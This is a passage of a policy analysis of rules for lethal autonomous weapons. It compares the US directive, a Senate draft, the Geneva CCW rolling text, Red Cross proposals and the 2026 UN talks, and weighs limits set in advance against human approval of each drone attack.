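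- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor the weapon;
- a way to intervene or end an attack;
- fail-safes that allow manual control;
- records of how the weapon selected its targets.

The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to make it more specific with this list. The text would also create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. It does not require a person to approve each conventional attack. The text is a committee draft and has no legal force unless Congress passes it and the president signs it.

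Parts of the list suit a CCA better than a cheap drone. A person can't supervise or take over a drone whose link is jammed. Courts or officials might decide that the controls need to work only while there is a link, but then the requirement would do little to ensure human control during the part of the attack where supervision is hardest. Enforcement is also a problem, because the Pentagon had asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of its operational testing office, which would judge whether the weapons worked as expected.

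Private companies have also tried to set limits. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's response "unprecedented coercive actions" and reports on a new policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Since the directive allows fully autonomous weapons that pass its review, "any lawful use" would seem to include them. If suppliers can't add their own limits, restrictions on these weapons depend more on the directive and the law.

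### The Geneva draft

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible elements of an agreement and held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to ThePrint, the draft deals with weapons that can "identify, select and engage" targets without human intervention.

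The American definition omits the word "identify", and adding it could narrow the rules. A government might argue that its drone is not autonomous because a person identified the kind of target beforehand, even if the drone then selected the specific target to attack. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair added a paragraph to address the worry that the word would narrow the definition.

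The draft's main test is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This is almost as flexible as the American phrase, but the December 2025 version, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), lists ways to meet it. A responsible chain of command must operate the weapon, and a human must assess the legal obligations. The people responsible must also be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting:

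- the types of target it may attack;
- how long it may operate;
- the area it may cover;
- the number of attacks it may make by itself.

The draft gives no figures for these limits, but a commander would still know from them what to decide in advance. The directive, by contrast, mentions time and area but has no general rule on the number of attacks.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) mainly criticized this part of the draft for not clearly banning weapons that lack human control, and the chair for deleting a requirement that weapons' effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Similar wording was back by August, according to a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026). The August text also prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit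 as the law of war requires.

Delegates were still arguing over the main phrase at the last session. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original wording but accepted "control and human judgment", saying it made clear that humans exercise the control.

The Red Cross wants to keep what is in the draft and add two rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. The second would let autonomous weapons attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. An ordinary truck carrying ammunition becomes a military objective through its use, so an autonomous drone could not attack it. The second rule would therefore prevent many autonomous attacks on supply convoys, which are now an important target for Ukraine's middle-strike drones. An operator could still select a truck, or a soldier, and let terminal guidance finish the attack, because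 the weapon would not be selecting the target.

### Two more years

By August, more than 70 countries had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that negotiations begin. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

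The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and the United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. But it does not specify how much a commander must know about each target before launching a weapon that will select it. The Geneva draft is meant to settle that question.

The November conference could act only by consensus, so any country could block an agreement. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines. The Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year. At 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, the delegates agreed to two years of discussion.

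The Science Diplomat, a news outlet, reported the result in November 2026 as a decision to start developing international rules, with no commitment to a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called it a softened agreement to extend discussions. Both descriptions are fair. The experts now have the task of writing rules by 2028, which is more than they had before, but the delegates did not decide whether the rules would be binding, and the countries that resisted a treaty can still block one.

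### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

Without a text, it is hard to know what either government promised. "Involved" could mean approving every shot, or just choosing an area and launching a swarm into it. The statement may still be useful if it makes officers on both sides more cautious or leads to talks on a more exact rule. Relying on it in a crisis would be unwise, because neither government could cite a specific term that the other had broken.

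### Numerous, cheap and out of contact

Most of these rules allow an attack by a drone that has lost its link, but on different conditions:

| Standard | Main requirement | Status | Could a drone without a link comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" human judgment; attacks within the intended time and area | In force, under revision | Yes |
| Senate committee text | Supervision and a way to end an attack | Committee draft | Doubtful once the link fails |
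| Geneva draft | Judgment and control suited to the context; limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks | Draft | Yes, if it keeps to the limits |
| Red Cross proposals | The draft's rules, plus no autonomous attacks on people | Proposal | Yes, against inherently military equipment |
| Approval of each attack | A person approves every target | Air Force promise for the CCA | Only if approval came before the link failed |
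| US–China understanding | Humans always "involved" | Spoken only | Unclear |

Approving a drone attack takes much less labour than flying the drone, so an army could automate nearly all the flying and still have a person approve each attack. This weakens the argument that large numbers of drones make human approval impractical. Ukraine made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, or about 12,300 a day. If it launched them all and a person spent one minute approving each attack, the approvals would take 205 hours a day, or about 26 people working eight-hour shifts. In practice Ukraine would need far more people, because attacks come in bursts and in many places at once.

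An error rate that seems acceptable for one weapon could do great harm across millions of them. At Ukraine's 2025 rate of production, one wrong attack in every 1,000 would mean 4,500 a year. None of the American or Geneva texts sets a limit on the total.

The senior review is difficult to apply to cheap drones because they change so quickly. Officials review a type of weapon rather than each drone, so a large order adds no work. But a substantial change in expected countermeasures is one of the reasons for a new review, and in Ukraine an enemy's countermeasures can change within weeks. If officials interpret this rule strictly, a drone may be obsolete before they approve it, but if they approve a broad range of future changes, they will know less about what they are approving. The most common cheap drones are exempt from the review because terminal guidance makes them semi-autonomous.

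Losing contact with the drone is the hardest problem for the rules, because both supervision and last-minute approval need a communications link. Fibre-optic cables preserve that link over short distances. Beyond their range, a government must either approve each target in advance or set limits for the drone to follow.

### Limits in advance

Limits on time and area work without a radio link, because a drone can track the time and its own position and stop when it reaches the edge of its area, as long as jamming has not disrupted its navigation. A commander can also set these limits calmly, with maps and a legal adviser, whereas an operator who approves shots under fire may press the button out of habit.

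Limits on time reduce the number of chances to make a mistake:

**chance of a wrong attack = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(number of civilian vehicles it sees)**

Suppose 30 civilian vehicles an hour use a road, and a drone's software mistakes one in 1,000 for a tank. A drone that watches the road for ten minutes sees five vehicles and has a 0.5 percent chance of attacking at least one. If the same drone could land and wait beside the road for a whole day, it would see 720, and the chance would be 51 percent, even though its software is no worse.

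A limit on the number of attacks has little effect on an expendable drone, which can attack only once. It matters more for a CCA with two missiles and most for a swarm, but a limit on each drone would still let a swarm of 100 make 100 attacks. The Geneva limit would therefore work better if it applied to the whole operation.

Limits can become outdated after the commander sets them. Soldiers may surrender, or refugees may start using a previously empty road. A government can also technically set a limit but make it so wide that it restricts very little.

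### Approval of each attack

A person who looks at a target just before an attack can notice that soldiers have surrendered or that an ambulance has stopped next to a tank. The law requires commanders to weigh the military value of an attack against the likely harm to civilians. That judgment depends on the particular place and moment, so it is difficult to make for targets that nobody has seen yet.

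Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is a moral wrong that better technology can't fix, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. The accountability argument is less decisive than the moral one because, as Hinds also says, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon remains responsible for its use. But it may be hard to convict a commander who set reasonable limits and could not have foreseen what the software did. If a person has to approve each attack, there is at least someone who chose the target.

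Human approval is less useful when the operator has poor information. An operator who sees a blurred square on a screen may have less information about the target than the software has. Approval can also become outdated, since a person who selected a tank 40 seconds before impact can't see what has happened since the link failed. This is a reason to keep the time between approval and impact short, but not a good reason to give up approval, because the situation could also change after a drone selected the target itself, and no person would have judged that target at all.

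Setting limits in advance, rather than having a person approve each target, is easier to justify in defence against other drones and missiles. Defenders may have only seconds to respond, many weapons may arrive together, and they usually have nobody aboard. In attacks on people or occupied vehicles, approving each target is safer and usually possible, if necessary before the communications link fails. The directive's exemptions and the Red Cross's proposals are both broadly consistent with this distinction, although the directive would also let officials approve autonomous attacks on people.

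Any such rule would be hard to enforce between countries. The same drone can attack with or without approval, depending on its software and orders, and an inspector could not tell whether its owner would require approval in a war. The records that the Senate committee wants would help an investigation. A CCA could bring its records home, but an expendable drone destroys its own on impact. It would have to transmit them first, and a jammer that cuts off its operator would probably block that transmission too.
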